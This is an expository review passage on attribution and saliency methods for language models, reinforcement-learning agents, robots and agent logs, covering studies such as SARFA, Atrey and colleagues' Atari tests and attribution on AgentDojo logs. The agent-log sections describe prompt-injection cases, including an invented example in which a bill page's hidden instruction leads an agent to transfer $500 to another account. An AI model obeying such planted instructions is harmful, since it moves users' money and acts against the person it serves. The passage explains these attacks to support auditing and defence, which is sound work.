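The input scores usually offered an explanation for the qualifying failures on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was mathematics, where many errors remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the relevance through the model's layers. An appendix lists 57 qualifying failures on instructions, programming and mathematics, and the input scores offered no explanation for 23 of them. The percentages reported for the same benchmarks imply considerably more than 57 qualifying failures, so the overall success rate is uncertain.

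Deciding whether a map explained a failure also required judgement. Two annotators agreed on 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, before discussing their criteria, and on 88 per cent of the programming cases afterwards. The most common explanation was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. This nearly restates the failure, because a model that gave enough weight to "commas" in an instruction to avoid them would not have written one.

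Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 60 failures, in which they masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with relevance propagation under the rules of Achtibat and colleagues, 2.0 under those of Ali and colleagues, and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Both versions of relevance propagation succeeded every time, while the gradient failed in about 3 per cent of cases. The experiment shows that the scores identify tokens the wrong choice depended on. But it includes no random ranking for comparison, and the model may have switched to another wrong token.

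The scores were fairly stable when the alternative token changed. Across 12 failures, each tested with three further alternatives, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. The larger limitation is that the method explains one token at a time. An error that builds up over several steps of reasoning may have no first wrong token, and Tan and colleagues suggest attributing whole phrases or steps instead.

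## Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A mistake can develop over several tokens in a language model and over hundreds of moves in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Each move changes what the agent observes next, but an attribution map covers only one move.

People tend to read an attribution map of a game screen as they would read one of a photograph, but they usually want it to explain something that lasts for many frames, such as a plan to break through a wall. Counterfactual explanations show how an input would have to change to alter the output. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) similarly argue that counterfactual methods designed for single predictions don't carry over directly to agents with goals and plans.

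The user also has more numbers to choose from. Besides action probabilities or action values, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, an agent may compute a state value V(s), an estimate of the total future reward from that state. The difference

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

is called the advantage. It shows how much better an action is than the agent's usual play in that state. Like the difference between two action values, it leaves out what all the actions share.

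### Blurring parts of the screen

The best-known maps for game-playing agents come from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Their perturbation method blurs a small area around one point of the frame and measures how the agent's outputs change. The altered frame is

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

where x is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask M is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it. The agent has two outputs, a policy and a state value, and each gets its own map:

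policy score = ½ Σₐ (zₐ(x) − zₐ(x′))²

value score = ½ (V(x) − V(x′))²

Here zₐ is the network's raw score for action a, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues computed both scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered frames for an 80-by-80 screen.

Blurring avoids the hard edges of a grey square, but it hardly changes an area of uniform colour. An empty corridor therefore scores close to 0 even if the agent relies on it being empty. The policy score can also be high when the policy has not changed, because lowering every action's raw score by the same amount does not change the action probabilities.

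One agent beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of actions.

That may be right, but there is another possible explanation for the map. The agent had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame. An agent that remembers the ball's position and speed loses little information when the ball is blurred in one frame, so the low score doesn't show that the ball was unimportant.

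A planted-answer test gives better support for the method. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of pixels to the top of the screen that showed the move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but in all three games the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for agents that could use them.

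The maps also helped people notice the difference. Among 31 students who watched both kinds of agent play Breakout, the share who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent after they saw the maps.

### Scoring one move instead of all

The blur method combines changes in the scores of all actions, so an object can score highly because it matters to a move the agent didn't make. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to explain only the chosen action â. It first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

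P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

It then removes a unit, such as a chess piece, and computes how much this share falls, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). The score is specific to â because a removal that lowers every action value equally gives Δp = 0.

The second part measures how much the removal changes the ranking of the other actions. SARFA leaves out â, converts the remaining values into shares in the same way, and compares the shares before and after the removal using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

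K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In one chess position, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. Neither White's queen nor a black pawn on c6 affects the move, but without that pawn, moving the bishop to b4 would be more attractive.

To see how the formula treats these pieces, suppose White has only three moves (Bb6, Bb4 and one other), with values 3, 1 and 1. The values in the table are invented.

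| Piece removed | New values | Fall in value of Bb6 | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | −6, −8, −8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight on a4 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Black pawn on c6 | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Ranking the pieces only by the fall in the action value would put the queen first. SARFA gives the queen 0 and ranks the knight first. But the pawn still scores 0.45, only slightly less than the 0.48 it would get without the second part of the formula. The reduction can be larger in a real position, where White has dozens of other moves.

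Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players, who solved 56.7 per cent without a saliency map and 72.4 per cent with SARFA's maps. The players did worse with misleading maps than with none, solving 40.8 per cent with maps that used the blur method's scoring rule and 24.6 per cent with maps that used the fall in action value. In a second test on 100 puzzles, SARFA's maps agreed best with the pieces that three expert players had marked as important.

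Both results concern plausibility, since a map that highlights the right pieces can help someone solve the puzzle whether or not the program used those pieces. Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that removing pieces can't reveal the importance of an empty square, that some altered positions may be impossible, and that scoring pieces one at a time misses their interactions.

### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

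In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers to see how researchers used saliency maps. In 11 of those papers, they found 46 claims about Atari agents that relied on the maps. All 46 treated highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

Some of the claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Other researchers tested their suspicion that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route by placing an extra pellet beside that route. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves.

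Atrey and colleagues propose writing every claim based on a saliency map in three parts: which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. The tester changes the game's state, lets the game draw the new screen, and checks whether the map and the behaviour change as the claim predicts. Blurring changes only pixels and can produce a screen the game would never draw.

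"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tests three claims with Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The agents were trained on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. For each claim, the paper computes three kinds of map: gradient maps, blur maps, and object maps, which show how much the action value changes when a whole object is covered with the background colour.

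Good Breakout agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around above it. The map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the map's scores around the tunnel became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The scores depended on location, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

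In the game Amidar, attribution maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent used the score to tell where it was on its usual route. They changed the display by resetting it at intervals, filling it with random numbers, freezing it or making it count down. The agent's total reward fell by different amounts depending on the change, but the attribution to the display hardly changed.

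In Amidar, attribution seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. The researchers first compared enemies' distance from the player with their attribution over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved highlighted enemies nearer to the player or further away.

The table gives the range of correlations for two of the kinds of map, across the four changes to the score display or the five enemies. A negative correlation for enemies means that closer enemies scored higher.

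| Comparison | Object maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reward and change in the display's attribution | 0.04 to 0.27 | −0.10 to −0.02 |
| Enemy distance and attribution, ordinary play | about −0.3 to 0.12 | −0.32 to −0.19 |
| Enemy distance and attribution, enemies moved | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

The results for the blur maps show why it is worth altering the game. In ordinary play, the correlations for all five enemies were weak but in the predicted direction. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were close to zero and their signs varied. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but cannot establish an explanation.

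### What the experiments leave open

The maps may have been faithful in all three cases. A network can respond strongly to a tunnel on one side of the screen and weakly to one on the other, and a faithful map should show that difference. In Amidar, changing the score display altered the agent's play, so the maps correctly marked it as important, but they could not show how the agent used the display.

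Some of the measurements are also crude. When an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues set its attribution to zero for the rest of the period but carried its last reward forward, so how long it survived affected both measures. An agent might also react only to enemies a few steps away on the same path, which a correlation with distance over the whole maze could miss.

The study examined only two games and one learning algorithm. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated changes to work less well on agents with a memory, because such agents may remember the earlier states. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, add that a person still has to look at the maps to form and check each hypothesis. They therefore ran automatic tests.

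### Randomisation and insertion on four games

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods: occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They tested the methods on agents trained to play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 frames from each game. All the agents computed action values.

The first test was the randomisation test used on image classifiers, which scrambles the network from the output layer down. Most of the attribution maps changed substantially, but those from the blur method changed little when only the output layer was scrambled. Scoring only the chosen action made the blur method's maps depend far more on that layer, while replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

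The formula probably explains this. The output layer combines the activity of the layer below with separate weights for each action, and the blur method sums the squared changes across all actions. Random weights roughly preserve the total size of a change, so areas that strongly affect the layer below still score highly. The score of a single action depends much more on that action's weights.

LIME's maps for trained and scrambled networks had very similar edges, although the other two similarity measures showed clear differences. Huber and colleagues think the edges were similar because of how LIME divides the screen into regions. LIME gives each region one score, and the borders between regions stay the same whatever the network has learned.

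They then ran an insertion test, which reverses the deletion test. It starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers the highest-scored pixels first, 84 at a time, or about 1.2 per cent of the screen. After each step, the tester records either the action value or the advantage of the action the agent originally chose. Huber and colleagues used the action value as a measure of the state's value and divided it by its value on the intact frame. A higher average over all steps counts as better.

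The table gives the averages for Pac-Man when the test covered pixels with black or with random values.

| Method and its replacement | State value, black | State value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
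| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The best method depends on the target. Occlusion did best on state value and SARFA on the advantage, provided that each used a suitable replacement. In the maps Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the in-game score, while all the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but is little help in deciding which way to turn. Someone who reads a value map as an explanation of the agent's next move may therefore give the score too much weight.

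The choice of replacement values mattered just as much. In the tests of state value, black occlusion scored best when the replacement was black but worse than a random map when the replacement was random. Grey occlusion did the reverse. Huber and colleagues had avoided the deletion test because it is too similar to how occlusion methods work, but the insertion test had the same weakness. When the test measured the advantage and used random replacement values, a random map scored better than every method in the main comparison on Frostbite and Space Invaders.

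An average of 3.08 is also suspicious, because it means that the agent gave partly covered frames about three times the value of the intact frame, on average. A black screen with a few objects is unlike anything in normal play, so a high value there may reflect off-distribution behaviour more than the map's faithfulness. Results varied widely between frames, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for that average.

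### Shapley values for actions, performance and predictions

Both kinds of test measure the agent's output on a single frame, and neither shows whether a highlighted object helped the agent succeed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) points out that attributing the value estimate doesn't show this either. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is always 0 and every square gets an attribution of 0. Yet the agent needs to see two of the opponent's marks in a row to know that it must block the third.

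Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, therefore separate three questions: why the agent acted as it did, how its observations affected the reward it went on to collect, and why someone would predict that reward. Shapley values need to know what the agent would do if it could see only some features, C. Beechey and colleagues use its average behaviour over the states it normally visits in which those features have the same values:

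π_C(a | s) = E[π(a | S) | S_C = s_C]

To explain behaviour, they attribute this probability to the features. To explain performance, they let the agent act on the partial information in the current state and follow its normal policy afterwards, and they measure the expected total reward.

In one example, a car reaches two junctions in turn. The sign at the first shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for arriving. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip in failure.

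The table shows the target output when the car sees nothing and when it sees the arrow, the distance or both. The results for the value estimate follow from the same definitions if the estimate is exactly right.

| Junction and target | Sees nothing | Sees either or both | Credit to arrow | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First, performance | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
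| First, value estimate | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second, probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second, performance | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second, value estimate | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the reward. It slightly lowers the value estimate because the car still has further to go than at the second junction. The results for the turn, the reward and the value estimate are all correct, but it would be a mistake to read one as another.

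The scores for behaviour also have a weakness, because they describe what information the action depended on, which may include features the network ignores. Even if the car reads only the arrow, the distance gets half the credit, since on these roads either one reveals where the car is. Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that draws the unseen features independently of the known ones. This gives an ignored feature a score of 0, but it can create impossible signs, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of 2 miles.

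Attributing a policy's performance to its inputs can reveal information that makes the policy perform worse. For a simulated taxi that had not yet picked up its passenger, seeing the destination had a negative score. A taxi that knew the destination but not the passenger's location was more likely to drive to the destination empty.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Beechey and colleagues calculated exact values for a Minesweeper board with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. Larger problems require simulated runs and a model of which states occur together, for every group of features that the method samples. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the same three targets and looks for calculations that need less computation.

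### Robots, navigation and driving

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot. Recent tests on them often change part of the input and let the robot continue, which is called closed-loop testing. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) ranks blocks of input, replaces the highest-ranked ones and runs the robot again from the same starting position. A second test keeps only those blocks and replaces everything else.

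*IMPACT-VLA* scored 0.810 on a summary measure of lost success when the high-ranked blocks were replaced, but only 0.104 on the corresponding measure of recovered success when they alone remained. The robot needed those blocks, but they were far from enough for it to succeed. The method did better on both measures than a ranking by the immediate change in action, so a block's effect on the next movement only imperfectly predicts its effect on the task. But its attributions, like the test, rely on altered runs, so the test may favour them.

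In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) combined attention weights with gradients in a single backward pass, which takes much less computation. They tested the maps on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO. For each new batch of actions, they chose again which regions to hide, and they compared the results with those from hiding random regions of the same size.

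The maps clearly beat random regions on both Meta-World and LIBERO. On Meta-World, they also beat a method based on averaged attention weights until so much of the image was hidden or restored that the effect levelled off. On LIBERO, they beat that method only when more than half of the image patches remained visible.

Agrawal and colleagues use the sum of the squared action outputs as the target output, which measures the size of the movement. When an arm is moving along one axis, the gradient of this sum is zero for any small change at right angles to that axis. An object that makes the arm start to turn could therefore get a low score, although its position matters. A target that distinguishes left from right would be better for explaining why a robot went left.

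*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) studies agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. It subtracts the average effect of random masks from the effect of hiding the highlighted areas, because any mask may disturb the policy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a similar intervention on the text of driving policies that write out their reasoning. Changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning should make the car turn right.

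### Testing a map by changing the environment

The Pong agent is a good case for such a test because its map suggested that it was repeating a fixed series of moves against a predictable opponent and had little need to watch the ball.

1. **Write down the claim and what would refute it.** If the agent repeats a fixed series, it should miss the ball when the ball takes a new path. If it adjusts and returns the ball, the claim is wrong.
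2. **Choose the target output.** Use the probability or advantage of the chosen action to explain a move, and the total reward to explain success. A map of the state value answers neither question.
3. **Check recorded games first.** If the agent already returns balls from many angles with different movements, the claim may fail without any experiment. A correlation in recorded games still needs a test.
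4. **Change the state of the game, not the pixels.** Start the ball at a slightly different angle or delay the opponent's paddle, and let the game draw the screen. If the simulator doesn't allow this, edit the image into one that the game could have produced.
5. **Account for memory.** Make the change at the start of a rally and keep it in place. A change to one frame may have no effect because the agent remembers the frames before it.
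6. **Add a control.** Make a change of similar size that the claim says should not matter, such as altering the displayed score. If it disrupts play just as much, the agent may simply be sensitive to anything unfamiliar.
7. **Let the game continue.** Run the original and altered versions many times from the same starting states, and record the actions and the final reward as well as the new maps. If the behaviour changes but the map doesn't, as with Amidar's score display, the map can't explain how the agent uses what it highlights.
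8. **Repeat the test on agents from other training runs.** A result for one agent may describe a habit of that agent and not what the training usually produces.

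## Scoring the steps of an agent log

Testers can restart a video game as often as they need to, but when an agent has moved money or sent emails, they often have only its log to study. Most attribution methods for such agents therefore work on the finished log, measuring how much each earlier part affects the probability of a given action.

### From a log to a ranking

The procedure has four steps:

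1. **Split the log into units.** The usual unit is a component, such as a user message, a piece of the agent's reasoning, or a tool call together with its result. A long system message may need splitting further, so that each rule in it gets its own score.
2. **Fix the action.** The tester copies the exact text of the action, including the tool's name and arguments. Everything before it is a candidate cause.
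3. **Score the candidates** by incremental scoring, leave-one-out, ContextCite or gradients.
4. **Look inside the top components.** If a high-scoring component is long, score its sentences separately.

A language model reads some or all of the components before the action and computes the action's log-probability. A component's incremental score is how much the log-probability rises when that component is added to all the earlier ones. Its leave-one-out score is how much the log-probability falls when only that component is removed, divided by the number of tokens in the action. Dividing by length makes actions of different lengths easier to compare but doesn't change the ranking of components within one log.

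Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the web page with the bill contains a hidden instruction to send $500 to another account. The agent writes a note, "Next: send $500 to account 4471", and then makes that transfer. The log-probabilities in the table are invented. The transfer has a log-probability of −60 before the model reads anything. The leave-one-out scores are totals, not averages per token.

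| Component | Log-probability once added | Incremental score | Log-probability if it alone is missing | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | −40 | 20 | −3 | 1 |
| User's request | −34 | 6 | −3 | 1 |
| Web page | −10 | 24 | −4 | 2 |
| Agent's note | −2 | 8 | −10 | 8 |

Incremental scoring ranks the web page first, while leave-one-out ranks the agent's own note first. The note repeats the account number, so removing only the web page changes little. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the model could copy the number from the note, and the note exists only because of the web page.

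The system message comes a close second on incremental scoring because a bank transfer in the right format is extremely unlikely without any context, and the system message makes every transfer more likely, including the one the user wanted. A contrastive target, here the difference in log-probability between the two transfers, would remove most of this credit.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on a decision but a large total effect, because it changed a later step. Leave-one-out on a fixed log misses this indirect effect. For example, it removes a web page but keeps the note that the agent wrote after reading it. Incremental scoring leaves out the later steps, but you have to run the agent again to see what the agent would have done without the web page.

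ContextCite, which fits a linear formula to the results of random removals, works on logs as it does on documents. Gradient methods need the least computation. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) used an average of 41 model runs per question for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. Their gradient method needed two forward passes and one backward pass.

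Liu and colleagues score each component by adding up the sizes of its token gradients and dividing by the square root of its number of tokens. If every gradient has size 1, a 400-token tool result scores 20 and a 25-token message scores 5. This still favours long components, but less than a plain sum, which would give 400 and 25. An average would give 1 for both.

A long, irrelevant step in an agent log can get a high total score because small token scores add up. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* hides a message in a long distracting text and asks the model to repeat it word for word, so the correct attribution is known. All the methods it tested gave some importance to irrelevant text, and more of it as the input got longer. With prompts of 10,000 tokens, irrelevant tokens could receive over 90 per cent of the total score. Individual tokens may still be ranked well. If a ten-token message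 gets 10 per cent of the score and 9,990 other tokens share the rest, the message tokens score on average about 110 times as much as the others. But the sum over a long, irrelevant tool result could easily exceed the sum over the message.

### Finding the labelled cause

Chen and colleagues compared incremental scoring and leave-one-out on a collection of 1,351 logs, of which they could score 1,349. The logs come from AgentDojo, which places malicious instructions in the data that an agent's tools return, and from two settings of a newer security benchmark, Agent3Sigma. The actions to explain fall into three groups:

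- **Task-aligned actions** advance what the user asked for, sometimes despite a malicious instruction in the log.
- **Unsafe actions** carry out something harmful.
- **Refusals** decline to do so.

Each log has one component labelled as the primary cause. Language models drafted and reviewed the labels, and people verified them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some logs allow other plausible explanations.

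The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. Chen and colleagues don't report the last column, but it follows from their counts of how often the labelled cause comes immediately before the action.

| Action | Logs | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Always choosing the last component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| Unsafe | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
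| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

Incremental scoring did slightly worse overall than choosing the last component before the action. It did much better on task-aligned actions, but always choosing the user's first message might also do well on these, because the user's request is probably the labelled cause in most cases. That rule would be a useful baseline.

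Both methods found the cause less often when other components came between it and the action.

| Action | Incremental, cause immediately before | Incremental, cause further back | Leave-one-out, cause immediately before | Leave-one-out, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | 41.3% | 30.1% | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 18.0% | 12.7% | 94.6% | 44.6% |

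The perfect scores mean little because those 117 logs typically had only two candidate causes, the system message and the user's request. When those logs are excluded, leave-one-out found the cause of a task-aligned action 12 per cent of the time.

Redundancy could explain much of this, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it. An agent that works on a request for several steps tends to restate it in its reasoning, searches and tool calls. By the time the agent acts, the original request may add almost nothing to the probability of the action, as with the web page in the bank example. Incremental scoring measures the request's effect when it first appears, before it has been restated. A refusal often comes straight after the harmful content, before anything has repeated it, so removing that content has a large effect. A tester could check this explanation by removing the request together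 with its later restatements. If the probability falls by much more than the sum of the drops from removing each one separately, they were redundant.

Redundancy doesn't explain why incremental scoring did so badly on refusals, even when the cause came immediately before the refusal. Chen and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. For these refusals it was 0.554, although only 18 per cent of the causes came first. The labelled cause must therefore have come second in at least about 60 per cent of the logs. The component ranked first may often have been the opening one, because its score includes the change from an empty context to a conversation. Starting from the system message instead of an empty context would be an easy way to test this.

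The unsafe actions from AgentDojo come closest to a planted-answer test, because if an agent carries out a malicious goal that only one tool result mentions, that result must have played a part. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause of these actions first in 60.2 per cent of 231 logs, and incremental scoring did so in 35.1 per cent. ContextCite's high success rate on hidden instructions in documents may therefore overstate how well attribution works on agent logs, where later steps can repeat the instruction.

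### Steps before and after the cause

Some unsafe actions develop over several steps, and Chen and colleagues label two kinds of chain in these logs. An attack chain shows how the malicious influence builds up, for example through messages that establish a pretext for a later request. An execution chain contains the steps that carry out the action, such as the searches an agent makes before it opens a file of passwords. Most labelled chains are short, and the average length is about one and a half components.

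Across the three sources combined, leave-one-out placed 77 per cent of the execution chain among its top three components, but only 23 per cent of the attack chain. Incremental scoring placed 42 per cent of the execution chain and 37 per cent of the attack chain in its top three. Results on attack chains ranged from 0 per cent on 30 AgentDojo logs to 62.5 per cent on 12 logs from one of the other settings.

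Leave-one-out probably does well on execution chains for the same reason it ranked the agent's note first in the bank example. The last steps before an action often contain its details, so removing them makes the action much less likely. Someone investigating how an attack started could easily mistake these steps for its origin.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chains are consistently harder to recover than the primary cause. Their results for leave-one-out don't fully support this. On AgentDojo, leave-one-out had a mean average precision of 0.773 for execution chains and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.738 for the primary cause. The two measures are equal when only one component is correct. In one of the other settings, the difference was much larger, 0.783 against 0.534.

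### Sentences inside a component

Knowing that a ten-page tool result mattered is of limited use. *The Why Behind the Action*, from which Chen and colleagues took the incremental score, therefore scores the sentences within each high-scoring component. It adds two quantities for each sentence s:

drop = log p(y | log so far) − log p(y | log so far without s)

hold = log p(y | s alone) − log p(y | log so far)

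Here y is the text of the action, and "log so far" means everything up to and including the component that contains the sentence. The drop measures whether the action needs the sentence, and the hold measures whether the sentence is enough by itself. When they are added, the probability given the log so far cancels:

drop + hold = log p(y | s alone) − log p(y | log so far without s)

The log stops at the component in question, so later restatements can't hide a sentence's effect, but earlier copies still can. A single sentence with no instructions around it is also very unlike a normal agent log, so the first term may reflect off-distribution behaviour.

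In one test case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user described buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice. In the highest-scoring sentence of that message, the user reported earning back $800 by using the laptop for freelance work. This suggests that the assistant had generalised too far from one good experience. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both acted as the assistant and computed the scores.

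Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five chose counted as correct. The combined score ranked a correct sentence first in 94.4 per cent of cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. But there were fewer than ten logs, and these percentages match 17 and 15 correct answers out of 18. Gradients ran out of memory on the longer cases and scored 70.0 per cent on the rest. The comparison is too small to show which method is better, and agreement with annotators shows only that the scores are plausible.

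### Asking about one aspect of an action

A single action can involve several decisions. When a customer-service agent cancels a flight, an auditor may ask which rule allowed the cancellation or where the reservation number came from. The rule may be in the system message and the number in something the user wrote, so one ranking of the log's steps can't answer both questions well.

Liu and colleagues built a collection of 1,396 such questions. Each question is about which rule an action followed, where one of its values came from, how an earlier failure led to it, or what caused an unsafe action. Each has one labelled source. The main test used 1,041 questions about logs from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's weights aren't public, so all the scores came from three small open models that hadn't taken the actions.

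To focus a gradient on one question, Liu and colleagues present the model with a choice between two descriptions. One is the actual action, and the other is an alternative without the aspect in question, such as acting without committing to that reservation number. The target output is

J = ½ × (M₁ + M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the differences between the model's raw scores for the two answers. The answers swap their labels, A and B, between the two runs, so that a preference for one letter cancels out. The score of each token is the size of the gradient of J with respect to its embedding.

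Their full method then multiplies each token's score by

exp(R / τ)

where R is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the main words in the question. The constant τ sets how much this similarity matters. At τ = 0.1, which they chose for two of the three models, a token whose similarity is higher by 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the labelled source.

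| Method | Uses the question | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | no | 0.438 | 0.234 | 0.307 |
| Leave-one-out | no | 0.564 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| ContextCite | no | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Gradient, summed | no | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.448 |
| Gradient, divided by root of length | no | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Gradient of J | yes | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
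| Gradient of J, weighted by similarity | yes | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

Focusing the target output on the question raised the result by 0.09 to 0.13 on every model, so the contrastive target is useful for logs, as it was for single words. The comparison with the first three methods is less informative because Liu and colleagues didn't give those methods the question. Leave-one-out could use a contrastive target too, but nobody has reported how well it does with one on these questions. Among the methods that ignore the question, the gradient divided by the root of length did best on two models and worst on the third.

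Incremental scoring ranked the labelled source first for 25.9 per cent of the questions with Qwen, 6.5 per cent with SmolLM and 0.1 per cent (one of 1,041) with Granite. With Granite, the source was still in the top three for 41.9 per cent of the questions, but something else almost always ranked first, as with the refusals. The opening of the log is again a likely candidate. This extreme result probably reflects the scoring rule more than the logs. Anyone who uses incremental scoring should check whether the same position ranks first in nearly every log.

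Liu and colleagues also kept the log and action fixed and changed only the question. The full method's mean reciprocal rank was 0.671 with the original question and 0.510 with a vague question about the source of the action. With a question about a different aspect, it fell to 0.355, but it was 0.695 when measured against the correct source for that question. The rankings therefore follow the question, although this test used only 40 logs.

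### Substitute models and plausible labels

Liu and colleagues tested whether a substitute needs to resemble the acting model, using a smaller set of 255 questions about logs from Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights are public. They compared its gradients with those of other models and measured how often each model would have chosen the same actions. Models that matched its actions more often weren't consistently better at finding the labelled source. Two Granite models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, matched its actions much less often than a rerun of Qwen3.5-9B did, but their gradients ranked the source higher than Qwen3.5-9B's own gradients did.

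This helps auditors who can't get the acting model's weights, but it raises doubts about the labels. If the labels recorded what Qwen3.5-9B had used, we would expect its own gradients to match them best. Another possible explanation is that some models have noisier gradients than others. Even so, success on this collection can't show that an attribution is faithful to the model that acted.

One error that Liu and colleagues analyse shows the difference between matching the label and being faithful to the model. A customer asked an agent to find his new address in his order history. The ZIP code first appeared in a tool result at step 12. The agent used it at step 17 to change the address of an order, and again at step 18 to update the customer's account. The task was to identify where the ZIP code in step 18 had come from. The labelled source was step 12, but the gradient method's answer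 was step 17, so it was counted as wrong. However, the model may well have copied the code from step 17, where it had appeared most recently, in which case step 17 would be the faithful answer.

Such cases are common. In nearly three quarters of its errors on questions about a value's origin, the method picked a later mention of the right information. The labels define the source as the place where the relevant information first takes effect, which is sensible for an audit but is not a measurement of the model.

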